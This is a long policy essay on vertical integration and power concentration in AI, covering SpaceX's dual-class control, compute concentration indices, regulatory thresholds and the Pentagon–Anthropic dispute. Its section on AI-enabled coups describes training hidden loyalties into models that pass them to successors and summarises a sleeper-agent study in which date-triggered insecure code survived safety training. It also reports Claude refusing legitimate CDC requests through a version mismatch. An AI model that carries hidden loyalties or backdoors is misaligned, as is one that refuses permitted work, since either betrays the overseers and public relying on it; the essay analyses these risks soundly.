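Research is mixed on whether dual-class shares harm investors, and the answer depends partly on a company's age. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste compared American dual-class companies with similar single-class ones in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2018). On average, investors valued the dual-class companies more highly when they listed, but that advantage disappeared within about six to nine years.

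Robert Jackson, then an SEC commissioner, reported a similar pattern in a 2018 speech. His staff examined 157 dual-class listings from the previous 15 years. Seven or more years after listing, companies with permanent special votes traded at a significant discount to those whose special votes expired. This supports Bebchuk and Kastiel's argument about time, although founders who accept an expiry date may differ from those who refuse one.

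*Extreme Governance* (2010), by Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick, found that insiders at American dual-class companies held on average about 60% of the votes and 40% of the equity. Companies were worth more when insiders owned more of the equity and less when they held more of the votes. This result weakened under a method designed to separate cause from coincidence, so the votes may not have caused all of the difference in value.

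Evidence from share returns is more favorable to founder control. The index company MSCI found that companies with unequal voting rights did better than the market as a whole between November 2007 and August 2017, and that excluding them would have lowered an index's return by about 0.3 percentage points a year. Those years were very good for technology companies, many of which have unequal voting rights, so the voting structure may explain little of the difference.

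Together, the studies suggest that founder control is often harmless or useful to investors early on and more likely to cost them money later. They are much weaker evidence about SpaceX, which was already 24 years old when it listed and is far larger than the typical company in any of the samples. They also measure only the financial effects on shareholders.

### Shareholders and everyone else

A decision can be good for shareholders and bad for other people. If SpaceX raised its profits by pushing rural schools towards Grok, its shareholders would gain and the schools would have less choice. Conversely, a founder might turn down a profitable military contract for ethical reasons, and the shareholders would lose the profit.

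Some decisions barely affect shareholders. When Starlink terminals around Kherson lost service in 2022, the outage harmed soldiers who owned no part of SpaceX. A few hundred subscriptions made almost no difference to the company's finances, so an investor who cared only about returns would have had no reason to object. Clinics, chatbot users and voters who own no shares are in the same position as those soldiers.

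One vote per share would therefore change less for the public than the pension funds' letters might suggest. Musk would still have influence. In October he owned about 45% of SpaceX, counting shares he has not yet earned, which would be enough to win any vote in which at least a fifth of the other shares did not take part. But he would lose his guaranteed majority, and if the special rights of Class B were also removed, a united majority of shareholders could replace him.

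That would matter most for decisions that damage the company. Independent directors would have good reason to stop a chief executive from acting on personal hostility by cutting off a tenant that pays $3 billion a month. They would have much less reason to stop him from cutting off a smaller rival if the company would profit from it. Dispersed ownership checks personal motives, but shareholders who want higher returns may encourage a company that owns several layers to exploit its control of them.

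Cohen's concern about founders' power over society is therefore separate from the pension funds' concern about their savings, even though both object to the same shares. The organisational sociologist Jerry Davis argues in *Corporate Purpose Needs Democracy* (2021) that companies need more democratic control if their stated purposes are to mean anything. Even one vote per share would give a fund with a billion shares a billion votes on how Starlink treats a remote clinic, without giving the clinic's patients any.

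## From a dominant company to lasting political power

People who own no shares in SpaceX can still elect governments with the power to regulate it. Some researchers fear that AI could weaken this protection too. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes power concentration as a systemic risk, meaning one that can arise from how society uses AI even if no single system misbehaves. In the worst case, a few people would hold power that nobody else could check or reverse.

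A company that owns several layers could get there in four steps:

1. Profits from one layer pay for the next.
2. Customers and government agencies come to depend on the company.
3. AI replaces employees who could once have refused or exposed an improper order.
4. The owner gains leverage that elections and courts cannot readily undo.

All four steps happening is much less likely than any one of them happening. If each step had an even chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would happen one time in 16. But the steps can reinforce each other, since an owner with political leverage can win contracts that pay for more data centres.

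### From profits to dependence

The first step is already partly visible. Google's advertising profits paid for years of AI research before its models earned much. Starlink earns most of SpaceX's operating profit, but investors and lenders have paid for most of the company's AI expansion. Forecasts that AI will earn enough to pay for its own growth have not yet come true. If they did, owners would no longer depend on investors. Price competition could prevent this, because a developer cannot keep a large margin when its rivals sell equally good models.

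The second step has begun inside the American government. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and defence contractors have built it into products they sell to the government. Such suppliers take a long time to replace. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret projects, and a new supplier might wait as long.

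Agencies may reorganise their work so thoroughly around one supplier that they cannot go back, but this is still a forecast. An agency can avoid it by keeping a second supplier and staff who know how to do the job without either supplier.

### Who refuses an order when AI does the work?

Rulers need other people to carry out their orders. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Some officers refused or stalled, and within hours enough lawmakers had got inside to pass a vote ending martial law.

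Suppose an unlawful scheme needs 100 officials, and each independently has a 3% chance of refusing in public or telling a journalist. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. If AI lets five officials do the same work, the chance falls to about 14%. Real officials influence each other, so these figures are only illustrative, but a scheme is easier to keep secret when fewer people work on it.

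Copies of an AI model don't make up for the missing officials, because they mostly behave alike. A hundred copies with the same training and instructions would act more like one official than a hundred. This could benefit the public, since a model trained to refuse unlawful orders might refuse them everywhere, but its developer would decide what counts as a reason to refuse.

This can happen by accident. In a minor incident in 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main US public health agency, because the agency was using the commercial version instead of the government version. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem, and the court found no sign that the agency suspected malice.

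There is little evidence so far that AI has replaced officials in the positions where refusal matters most. The US federal workforce shrank by roughly 300,000 in 2025, but mainly because the Trump administration pressed employees to leave. The third step would fail if governments kept people in charge of decisions such as arrests and the use of weapons, even after machines could make those decisions more cheaply.

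No AI company has yet completed the fourth step, which is to escape the reach of elections and courts. But elections and courts may act too slowly. A new government inherits its predecessor's contracts and computer systems and may need most of its term to replace them. A government that could run its essential services for a year or two without the company could risk a confrontation with it.

### AI-enabled coups

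Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), take the third step to its extreme. Seizing a country has always required cooperation from soldiers and officials, and they argue that sufficiently capable AI could remove that requirement. They describe three ways this could happen:

- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey him personally, even when he breaks the law.
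- **Secret loyalty.** A company's leaders could train a hidden allegiance into models that armies and agencies then buy. If those models help to build their successors, they could pass the allegiance on.
- **Exclusive access.** A small group could keep the most capable models to itself and use them for strategy, hacking or weapons design before anyone else had a defence.

In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models with a hidden behaviour, which was to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A hidden political loyalty would be far more complex than a rule triggered by a date, because the model would have to detect when to act on it and the loyalty would have to survive years of updates and testing.

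All three routes also assume that AI will have much more capability or authority than it has now. In its negotiations with the Pentagon over the winter of 2025–26, Anthropic said that Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare. As long as an army needs human crews and commanders, those people can refuse orders.

Someone plotting to seize power would not need to own several layers. A developer that rented all its machines could still train a secret loyalty into a model, because a cloud company can see how much computing a customer uses but cannot easily tell what a model has learned. Integration would help more with exclusive access. The owner of a data centre could move thousands of machines to a secret project without an outside supplier noticing, and the owner of a satellite network could cut off opponents at a critical moment.

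### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose power without anyone plotting to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve human interests because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and because they depend on human workers.

The second reason is that people in power have always depended on other people's work. About 60% of American national income goes to workers, whose spending then helps decide what companies produce. Governments need taxpayers, and even dictators need soldiers and police, who might turn against them. If AI did most of this work, workers would lose their bargaining power. Citizens could still vote, but a government that no longer needed them would have less reason to respect the result.

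Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the process. A company that insists on human managers will lose business to one that doesn't, and a country with a slower human bureaucracy may fall behind its rivals. Companies that profit from automation can then use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to slow automation. The early stages might look like prosperity, with rising output and better public services, while people have less and less say over either.

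The argument holds even without vertical integration or concentration. A hundred small AI companies could produce the same result, and fiercer competition among them might do so sooner. Integration mainly gives one owner more ways to influence a government that is already losing its reasons to listen to voters.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose influence. That assumption may not hold, because people without incomes stop paying for chatbots, and serious unrest could disrupt the power stations and chip factories that AI needs. Progress might stall before the loss of influence became permanent, although a long period of unrest would itself be harmful.

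### The intelligence curse

Some countries rich in oil or other natural resources treat their citizens badly, in part because the government can live off that wealth without taxing them. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) predicts that AI will put governments everywhere in a similar position. If most taxes came from AI companies and the businesses using their models, a government would gain little by educating people or keeping them healthy enough to work.

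Most rich countries are far from that. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Drago and Laine put oil's share at about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

Evidence from oil states also shows that the curse is avoidable. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two countries with similar resource income per person. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share the money when they think their survival depends on it. Citizens would have a harder time convincing rulers of this if the police and army were fully automated.

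A 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, cited by Drago and Laine, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with strong democracies beforehand did not. Norway is the obvious example, but it still needs its citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and AI could in principle take over all those roles.

Drago and Laine expect AI developers to become a "horizontal layer of the economy", collecting money from every business that replaces workers with their models. They also expect the developers to expand vertically into other businesses, but the curse would operate without that expansion. Concentration would give each company more leverage over the government. A government that received 30% of its revenue from 50 AI companies could fine any one of them without much risk, but if a single company paid the whole 30%, ministers would think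 hard before taking it to court.

| Argument | How people lose power | Does anyone have to intend it? | What vertical integration adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-step sequence | One company becomes indispensable in several layers | Not until the last step | Profits and leverage that carry over between layers |
| AI-enabled coups | A few people gain control of loyal or uniquely capable AI | Yes | Compute that outsiders can't monitor, and control of communications |
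| Gradual disempowerment | Economies and governments stop needing people | No | Little |
| Intelligence curse | Governments and companies earn their money from AI instead of people | No | A chance for one company to collect most of the money |

Splitting up an integrated company would therefore weaken the four-step sequence and make some coups harder, but it would do very little about gradual disempowerment.

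### Musk's threat to withdraw Dragon

In June 2025 Donald Trump and Elon Musk fell out over a tax and spending bill. On 5 June Trump suggested saving money by ending the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Musk replied on X that SpaceX would begin decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft "immediately".

Dragon was then the only American spacecraft in regular service that could take astronauts to the International Space Station. Boeing's Starliner had malfunctioned on its first crewed flight a year earlier, and its two astronauts had come home in a Dragon. Without Dragon, NASA would have had to rely on Russia. Musk withdrew the threat within hours, after a stranger on X advised both men to cool off.

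Trump did not carry out his threat either. That July, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that most were vital to NASA and the Pentagon. The Washington Post reported that both agencies had urged other companies to hurry with their own rockets and spacecraft.

The government had already started to divide its launches among several companies. In April 2025 the Space Force assigned SpaceX 28 of 54 planned national-security missions and gave the rest to United Launch Alliance and Blue Origin. But a company assigned a launch may not have a rocket ready, and SpaceX still flew nearly all such missions that year.

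The two sides were close to a stalemate. The government could not quickly replace Dragon, and SpaceX would have lost a major customer and probably faced lawsuits for breach of contract if it had withdrawn the spacecraft. But the exchange showed how little there was to stop Musk from cutting off the country's access to its space station in anger. Nothing in the public record suggests that SpaceX's board discussed the threat before he posted it.

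### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic fared much worse when it confronted the same administration. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government require companies to supply goods and services for national defence. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Hegseth also said the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which would hold "any veto power".

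Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do business with it, even on work unrelated to the military. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are defence contractors and supplied most of Anthropic's computing capacity, so strict enforcement could have cut the company off from that capacity. An integrated developer that owned its data centres would have been less exposed to this particular threat.

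The dispute then went through two sets of courts, because the government had used two different laws:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 March | The Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
| 8 April | A federal appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend the designation |
| 27 August | A federal court in California finds unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech |
| 25 September | The Washington court upholds the designation under the other law, by two votes to one |
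| October | Anthropic asks all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case |

In April the Washington judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtained AI during a war, MeriTalk reported. The Californian judge, Rita Lin, was much less deferential. She found that the government had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance", and noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating a contract with the company it called a risk.

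In September, the appeals court accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, objected that the law does not treat a contractor's openly stated limits as a supply chain risk. The Californian ruling remains in force. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch.

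The government has a reasonable argument about dependence. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vital supplier creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of its product. Thayer wrote this for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. Ukraine's experience with Starlink shows that such uncertainty can be real.

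The argument was weaker against Anthropic, which could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its two restrictions, which were promises in a contract. The government at first claimed that Anthropic had a backdoor into the deployed model, but had abandoned that claim by August. A supplier that runs the network or the data centre can change or stop the service at any time, so it has much more power than one that hands over a model for others to run.

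The government also used export controls. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department invoked them to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the arrangement a licensing system in practice. Losing its best products for almost three weeks is costly for any developer, and the order took effect before a court could have fully reviewed it.

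### Who has the upper hand?

In these disputes, the side that could replace the other sooner had the advantage. The Pentagon had other AI suppliers, but NASA had no other American spacecraft ready. This fits the four conditions for infrastructural power, particularly the condition that substitutes are slow or costly.

Two cases cannot prove the point, though, and the companies differ in other ways. Musk had spent more than $250 million supporting Trump and other Republicans in the 2024 election and then worked in Trump's administration, while Anthropic's leaders had publicly criticised the administration's views on AI. Trump might have treated SpaceX more gently than Anthropic even if NASA could have used another capsule.

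Some layers of an integrated company are also easier to replace than others. The government could replace Grok with another model tomorrow, but it could not do the same with SpaceX's rockets. An integrated company can use its less replaceable businesses to protect the more replaceable ones. If officials wanted to withdraw Grok over a safety problem, they would have to consider how Musk might respond as the supplier of their launches and satellite communications. There is no public evidence that he has threatened to use SpaceX in this way.

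The American government remains stronger than any of these companies in a long conflict. It can tax them, prosecute their managers and finance their competitors. But it may have no substitute for a particular service for a few weeks or months, and a crisis may be over by then.

### A government that takes over all the layers

A government might also defeat an integrated company and take over its power. During Trump's June 2025 quarrel with Elon Musk, his former adviser Steve Bannon urged him to use the Defense Production Act to seize SpaceX. The Act provides no simple power to nationalise a company, but a government can gain influence in less overt ways, such as large contracts, threats of prosecution or part-ownership. In August 2025 the Trump administration acquired about 10% of Intel, though it accepted a passive role without a seat on the board.

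A government that controlled SpaceX would have all of the company's layers, where it would otherwise need several companies to cooperate. Suppose a president wants five companies, each owning one layer, to help with an unlawful plan, and each independently has a 30% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is about 83%. If one company owns all five layers, the chance of a refusal is 30%.

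One company's refusal can hinder a plan even if it doesn't stop it. After the attacks of September 2001, the National Security Agency asked American telephone companies for records of their customers' calls. In 2006 USA Today reported that Qwest, which served 14 western states, had refused because it doubted that the request was legal. The agency went ahead with records from other companies, but Qwest's refusal left a large gap in its data.

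Founder control makes this kind of takeover easier because the government needs to persuade or frighten only one person. The founder may also be a willing partner. SpaceX's free Starlink service in Iran and Venezuela suited American policy. If the anonymous officials who described the October limits on Ukraine are right, the White House has already used the network against an ally's wishes.

State control has one advantage over private control, since voters can remove a government but not Musk. That advantage lasts only while elections are fair. A government with access to private messages, internet connections and the most popular chatbots would have new ways to harass its opponents. It would probably gain less from propaganda, because hidden persuasion has changed opinions little in experiments so far.

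### Reasons to doubt the sequence

Even the most integrated companies depend on outside chip makers. Nvidia or TSMC could stop SpaceX's growth by cutting off its supply, and the American government could order Nvidia to do so. But installed chips keep working for years, so a cutoff would slow an owner down without removing the power it already had. Nvidia also wants to sell chips and has no obvious reason to police its customers' politics.

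A determined state can defeat a very rich founder, whatever his voting rights, because its police can reach him, his data centres and his launch sites. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, a payments company controlled by Jack Ma, shortly after he criticised them in a speech. By early 2023 he had given up control of the company. However, China's government had no independent courts or opposition parties to restrain it, and its victory gave the state even more power. A democracy that respects property rights has to move more slowly, and it may hold back if its own armed forces use the company's systems.

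Rivalry between owners is a better safeguard. Musk has spent years in public and legal disputes with OpenAI's Sam Altman, and neither would help the other take over a country. Several companies have models of similar quality, so exclusive access is hard to get today. That could change if one developer used AI to speed up its own research and pulled far ahead. Competitors can also agree about taxes and regulation while competing for customers, so their rivalry protects the public better against a coup than against laws that favour all of them.

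The most reassuring of these doubts may be that adoption will be slow. Drago and Laine accept that regulation, cost, unions and sceptical managers could delay the replacement of workers. They expect most companies to begin by hiring fewer junior staff, not by dismissing everyone. Government agencies have further reasons to delay, including security clearances and old computer systems.

Delay gives voters and legislators time to respond, but it can also hide what is happening. An agency that leaves a few vacancies unfilled each year can come to depend on AI without ever deciding to, and without anyone voting on it. The Pentagon could withstand its falling-out with Anthropic in 2026 because it had other suppliers and people who could do much of the work without Claude. After ten more years of retirements and unfilled posts, it might no longer have those people, even if it still had other suppliers.

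## How to tell when concentration has become a governance problem

Officials need a way to tell, before any dispute with a company, how much their government depends on it. The warning sign they know best is market share.

### Working out the concentration index

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) adds up squared market shares, so it gives big companies extra weight. A company with 40% of a market adds 1,600 points, while four companies with 10% each add 400 in total.

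The research group Epoch AI publishes the best public estimates of who owns AI chips. It converts every type of chip into an equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia accelerator. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100 equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million at the end of 2025. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives Epoch's approximate figures for the next four owners, from which the shares follow:

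| Owner | H100 equivalents (millions) | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.4 | 17% | 289 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.25 | 11.25% | 127 |
| Oracle | 1.05 | 5.25% | 28 |
| **Five together** | 14.2 | 71% | 1,225 |

Smaller cloud companies, SpaceX, Chinese companies and others own the remaining 29%. If thousands of tiny owners shared it, they would add almost nothing to the index. If no owner in this group has more than Oracle, the group can add at most about 150 points. The index for AI chips is therefore between 1,220 and 1,380. American agencies would call that moderately concentrated, a label they use for markets between 1,000 and 1,800.

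These are estimates, because companies rarely disclose how many chips they have. Epoch AI bases them mainly on Nvidia's revenue, analysts' reports and the buyers' capital spending. But even if Google's true share were 30%, the index would stay below 1,800.

Ownership is becoming more concentrated. The same five companies held 63% of AI compute in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The figures also go out of date quickly. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Epoch's Josh You estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, about 60% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2026 will come from chips less than a year old.

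### What the index leaves out

An index of who owns compute understates how much is used by companies that rent it. OpenAI owned almost none of the chips it used, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that it was using 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The index also overstates how much compute Google's AI researchers have, because Google rents out much of its compute or needs it for search and advertising.

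The index also does not count stakes short of a merger. Siegler (2026) argues in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* that large technology companies hold growing stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic to hedge their own AI work, and avoid controlling stakes because those would raise concerns. In 2000 the economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop proposed a modified index that includes such partial stakes. Suppose Gemini and Claude each had 20% of the chatbot market, and Google owned 14% of Anthropic but had no say in running it. The modified index would add 0.14 × 20 × 20, or 56 points, whereas a full merger would add 800.

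The 56 points reflect Google's weaker incentive to take customers from Claude, but the formula covers only one layer, so it leaves out Google's supply of chips and data centres to Anthropic. Cen and colleagues draw the industry as a network partly to show such links, including loops in which one company invests in a second, the second in a third, and the third in the first.

Current shares of computing power are also a poor guide to who will get future chips, because suppliers have already promised some of them under long contracts, and a newcomer cannot buy those. *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory* (Shilov, 2026) reports that large technology companies had made nearly $2 trillion in such purchase commitments by August 2026, including $811 billion from Google. Google accounted for about 40% of the commitments but 25% of the installed computing power,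 although the comparison is loose because the commitments cover more than AI chips.

The index also doesn't measure who controls each owner, so it would be the same whether a company was controlled by a few people or by a million equal shareholders. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have a voting majority at Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg has one at Meta. Those two companies owned about 36% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so three people could, in principle, decide what happens to that share.

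SpaceX illustrates all these gaps. If it owned 4% of the world's AI chips, it would add 16 points to the index. Its rockets, satellites and social network, and Elon Musk's shareholder votes, would add nothing.

### Concentration in each layer

The index is still useful for comparing layers:

| Layer | What the shares count | Index |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip design | Installed computing power, by designer | 2,900 to 6,800 |
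| AI chip ownership | Installed computing power, by owner | 1,220 to 1,380 |
| Cloud | Business spending on all cloud infrastructure | At least 1,420 |
| Launch | Mass sent to orbit, including SpaceX's own satellites | At least 6,400 |
| Launch | US national-security missions assigned in April 2025 | About 4,100 |
| Models | Use of frontier models | About 1,150 |

The wide range for chip design comes from disagreement over what to count. Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors in 2023, according to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, and that share alone would give an index of 8,100. But that figure excludes chips that companies design for themselves. Google's own designs provide about 4 million of the world's 20 million H100 equivalents, so Nvidia's share of the total must be under 80%, though it is still more than half. Chip design is highly concentrated at any share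 in that range.

Nvidia also depends on a few buyers. Its five biggest customers provided just over half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter ending January 2026. These customers have some bargaining power over Nvidia that a small developer lacks, and the larger ones are designing their own chips.

In cloud computing, Amazon had 28% of the market at the end of 2025, Microsoft 21% and Google 14%, according to Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. By the second quarter of 2026, the three together had 67%. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* reports that Amazon had lost two points in a year while Google had gained two. So the three compete with each other, even though their combined share remains high.

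Capital spending is a better guide to who could enter these markets. The OECD reports that the five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, with a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. By October, according to Fortune, the plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone came to as much as $740 billion. SpaceX spends much less than any of them, at about $70 billion. Amazon's capital spending has exceeded the cash its business produces, leaving it with negative free cash flow of $42.4 billion (Parekh, 2026, *‘The Gang’s All Here’ in AI. Amazon, SpaceXSI & Nvidia. ARD #196*). A start-up with no other business would have to borrow nearly all the money.

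The two launch figures differ because most of what SpaceX launches, by mass, is its own, whereas the Space Force deliberately split its missions among SpaceX (28), United Launch Alliance (19) and Blue Origin (7). Launch is highly concentrated by either measure.

### Rivalry among the models

Competition looks much healthier among models. The OECD found that the number of developers offering language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, while the number of active text models rose from 22 to 453. Most of those models matter little, so the OECD also counts the developers on the "economic frontier", those offering the best quality available at some price. That group has grown from two to eight in three years and now includes both large technology companies and specialised developers. A model typically stays on the frontier for only a few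 months.

The overall leader changes quickly too. On 28 October 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its general index. Three weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places.

Prices have fallen sharply, though how much depends on the measure. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for text models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or roughly half each year. Epoch's figure tracks the cheapest way to get a fixed result. Customers get the full benefit only if they switch to a cheaper model whenever one appears, so an office that has built its work around one supplier will benefit less.

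Lower prices also don't guarantee lower bills. The OECD measures the price per token, and an AI agent can use orders of magnitude more tokens per task than a chatbot.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also help keep prices down. The best come from Chinese developers and are some months behind the best closed models. If a closed developer doubled its prices, many customers could switch to a less capable open model. They would still need chips to run it, so open weights are a much weaker check on the companies that own data centres.

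### Why the OECD expects the risks to grow

The OECD concludes that models do compete with one another, but that the structural risks to competition are also "real, persistent and expected to intensify". Both can be true because they mostly concern different layers. Users can choose among many models, but the developers of those models choose among a few cloud companies and even fewer chip suppliers.

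The OECD's forecast rests partly on feedback loops. A developer with many users gets more data on what they want, which improves the model and attracts more users. AI that helps build its own successor could also widen an early lead. Search engines and social media were once competitive markets too, before a few companies came to control them.

Integration is the other main reason. A company that owns several layers can favour its own products and bundle AI with software that customers already use. If worries about hacking make customers reluctant to mix suppliers, a company that sells both the model and its security will have an advantage. Energy shocks and tighter credit also favour companies that own their infrastructure. The OECD adds that a developer could reserve its most capable model for favoured customers, giving large companies access that their smaller competitors lack.

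An AI crash could speed up concentration. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Tom Wheeler (2026), a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, warns that dominant companies could absorb their failing rivals, as happened in the railway busts, unless regulators act first. The smaller cloud companies, which rely on borrowed money, are the most likely to fail, and they are also the suppliers a developer would turn to if a large cloud provider refused to serve it.

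None of this is certain, and the frontier has so far become more crowded, despite predictions since 2023 that one developer would pull away from the rest. But the evidence of competition comes from model development, the layer that is easiest to enter, and several of the strongest developers rent compute from their rivals' owners. If compute became harder to rent, the number of good models could fall quite quickly.

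### The thresholds the law already uses

Lawmakers have had to set their own thresholds, each based on a particular worry. The table compares them by applying each one to SpaceX.

| Rule | What it measures | Trigger | Would it catch SpaceX? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US merger guidelines | Concentration in one market, and how much a deal adds to it | Index above 1,800 and a rise of more than 100 | Not for joining layers |
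| Monopoly law | Power in one market, together with harmful conduct | No fixed number | Possibly in launch |
| EU Digital Markets Act | Size of a platform between businesses and users | 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users, among other tests | Not so far |
| EU and UK rules on suppliers to finance | Damage to the financial system if a supplier fails | An official assessment | Only if banks come to rely on it |
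| EU AI Act | Compute used to train one model | 10²⁵ calculations | Yes, for its largest models |

A merger between companies in different layers doesn't change the concentration index in either layer, so the main American presumption against mergers doesn't apply. The US agencies can still challenge the deal if it gives the merged company control over something its rivals need, but they generally infer that control from a market share above 50%. SpaceX's share of compute is far below that.

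Merger regulators had even less power over the deal that put rockets, satellites and AI into one company. EU merger control applies when control changes hands, and American rules generally exempt transfers between companies that the same person controls. Musk already controlled both SpaceX and xAI, so under merger law the most striking case of vertical integration in AI was close to an internal reorganisation.

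Monopoly law applies even without a merger. In a 1945 case against the aluminium producer Alcoa, the American judge Learned Hand wrote that a 90% share was enough for a monopoly, 60% or 64% was doubtful and 33% was certainly not enough. The EU's top court has presumed since 1991 that a company with half the market is dominant. SpaceX could meet either standard in launch, depending on how a court defined the market. But being a monopolist is legal, so the authorities must also show that the company abused its position or excluded competitors, and by then the harm has usually happened.

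**Gatekeepers.** The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is meant to apply earlier. It imposes duties on any company that has either a market value of at least €75 billion or yearly EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion, and that runs a listed type of service that has passed the user thresholds for three years. The listed services include search engines, social networks, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing.

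Internet access is not on the list, so Starlink falls outside it. X is a type of service on the list, but in October 2024 the European Commission decided not to designate it a gatekeeper because it was not an important route for businesses to reach users. SpaceX's data centres might count as cloud computing, but they have a few very large tenants, far short of the threshold of 10,000 business users. A threshold based on the number of customers will miss a supplier whose few customers each serve millions of people.

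The Commission has faced a similar problem with the big cloud providers. In November 2025 it opened investigations into whether Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure should be designated as gatekeepers even though they did not meet the numerical thresholds, and it aimed to finish in about a year. A third investigation covered whether the DMA's rules suit cloud computing. Chatbots raise a different problem because the DMA does not list them by name. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, well over the threshold, but to designate ChatGPT the Commission would have to treat it as a search engine or a virtual assistant.

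Financial regulators have come closest to measuring dependence on technology suppliers. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, supervisors consider how much damage a supplier's failure would do, how important its bank and insurance customers are, whether they use it for critical work, and how hard it would be to replace. In November 2025 they named 19 critical suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not SpaceX, OpenAI or Anthropic.

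The British system works in much the same way, except that the Treasury makes the decision. The necessary rules have been in place since January 2025, but a year later the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any suppliers. Both systems are limited to finance. A hospital or school may depend on a supplier just as heavily, but no comparable regulator asks how long that supplier would take to replace.

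**Training compute.** The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of its top speed would pass that mark in about three days, so every frontier developer is well over it. The threshold is meant to identify models that might be dangerous, and it applies equally to a developer that owns a satellite network and one that rents every machine. The Commission can also consider a model's reach, including whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

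Google meets more of these thresholds than SpaceX does. It is a gatekeeper for Search, Android and several other services, a critical supplier to European finance, and a developer of models above the AI Act's threshold. But different officials apply each rule for a different purpose, and none of them is responsible for assessing what Google can do with all its layers combined.

### A practical test

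A better test would start with the people who rely on a service. The conditions under which control of infrastructure becomes power over others suggest four questions:

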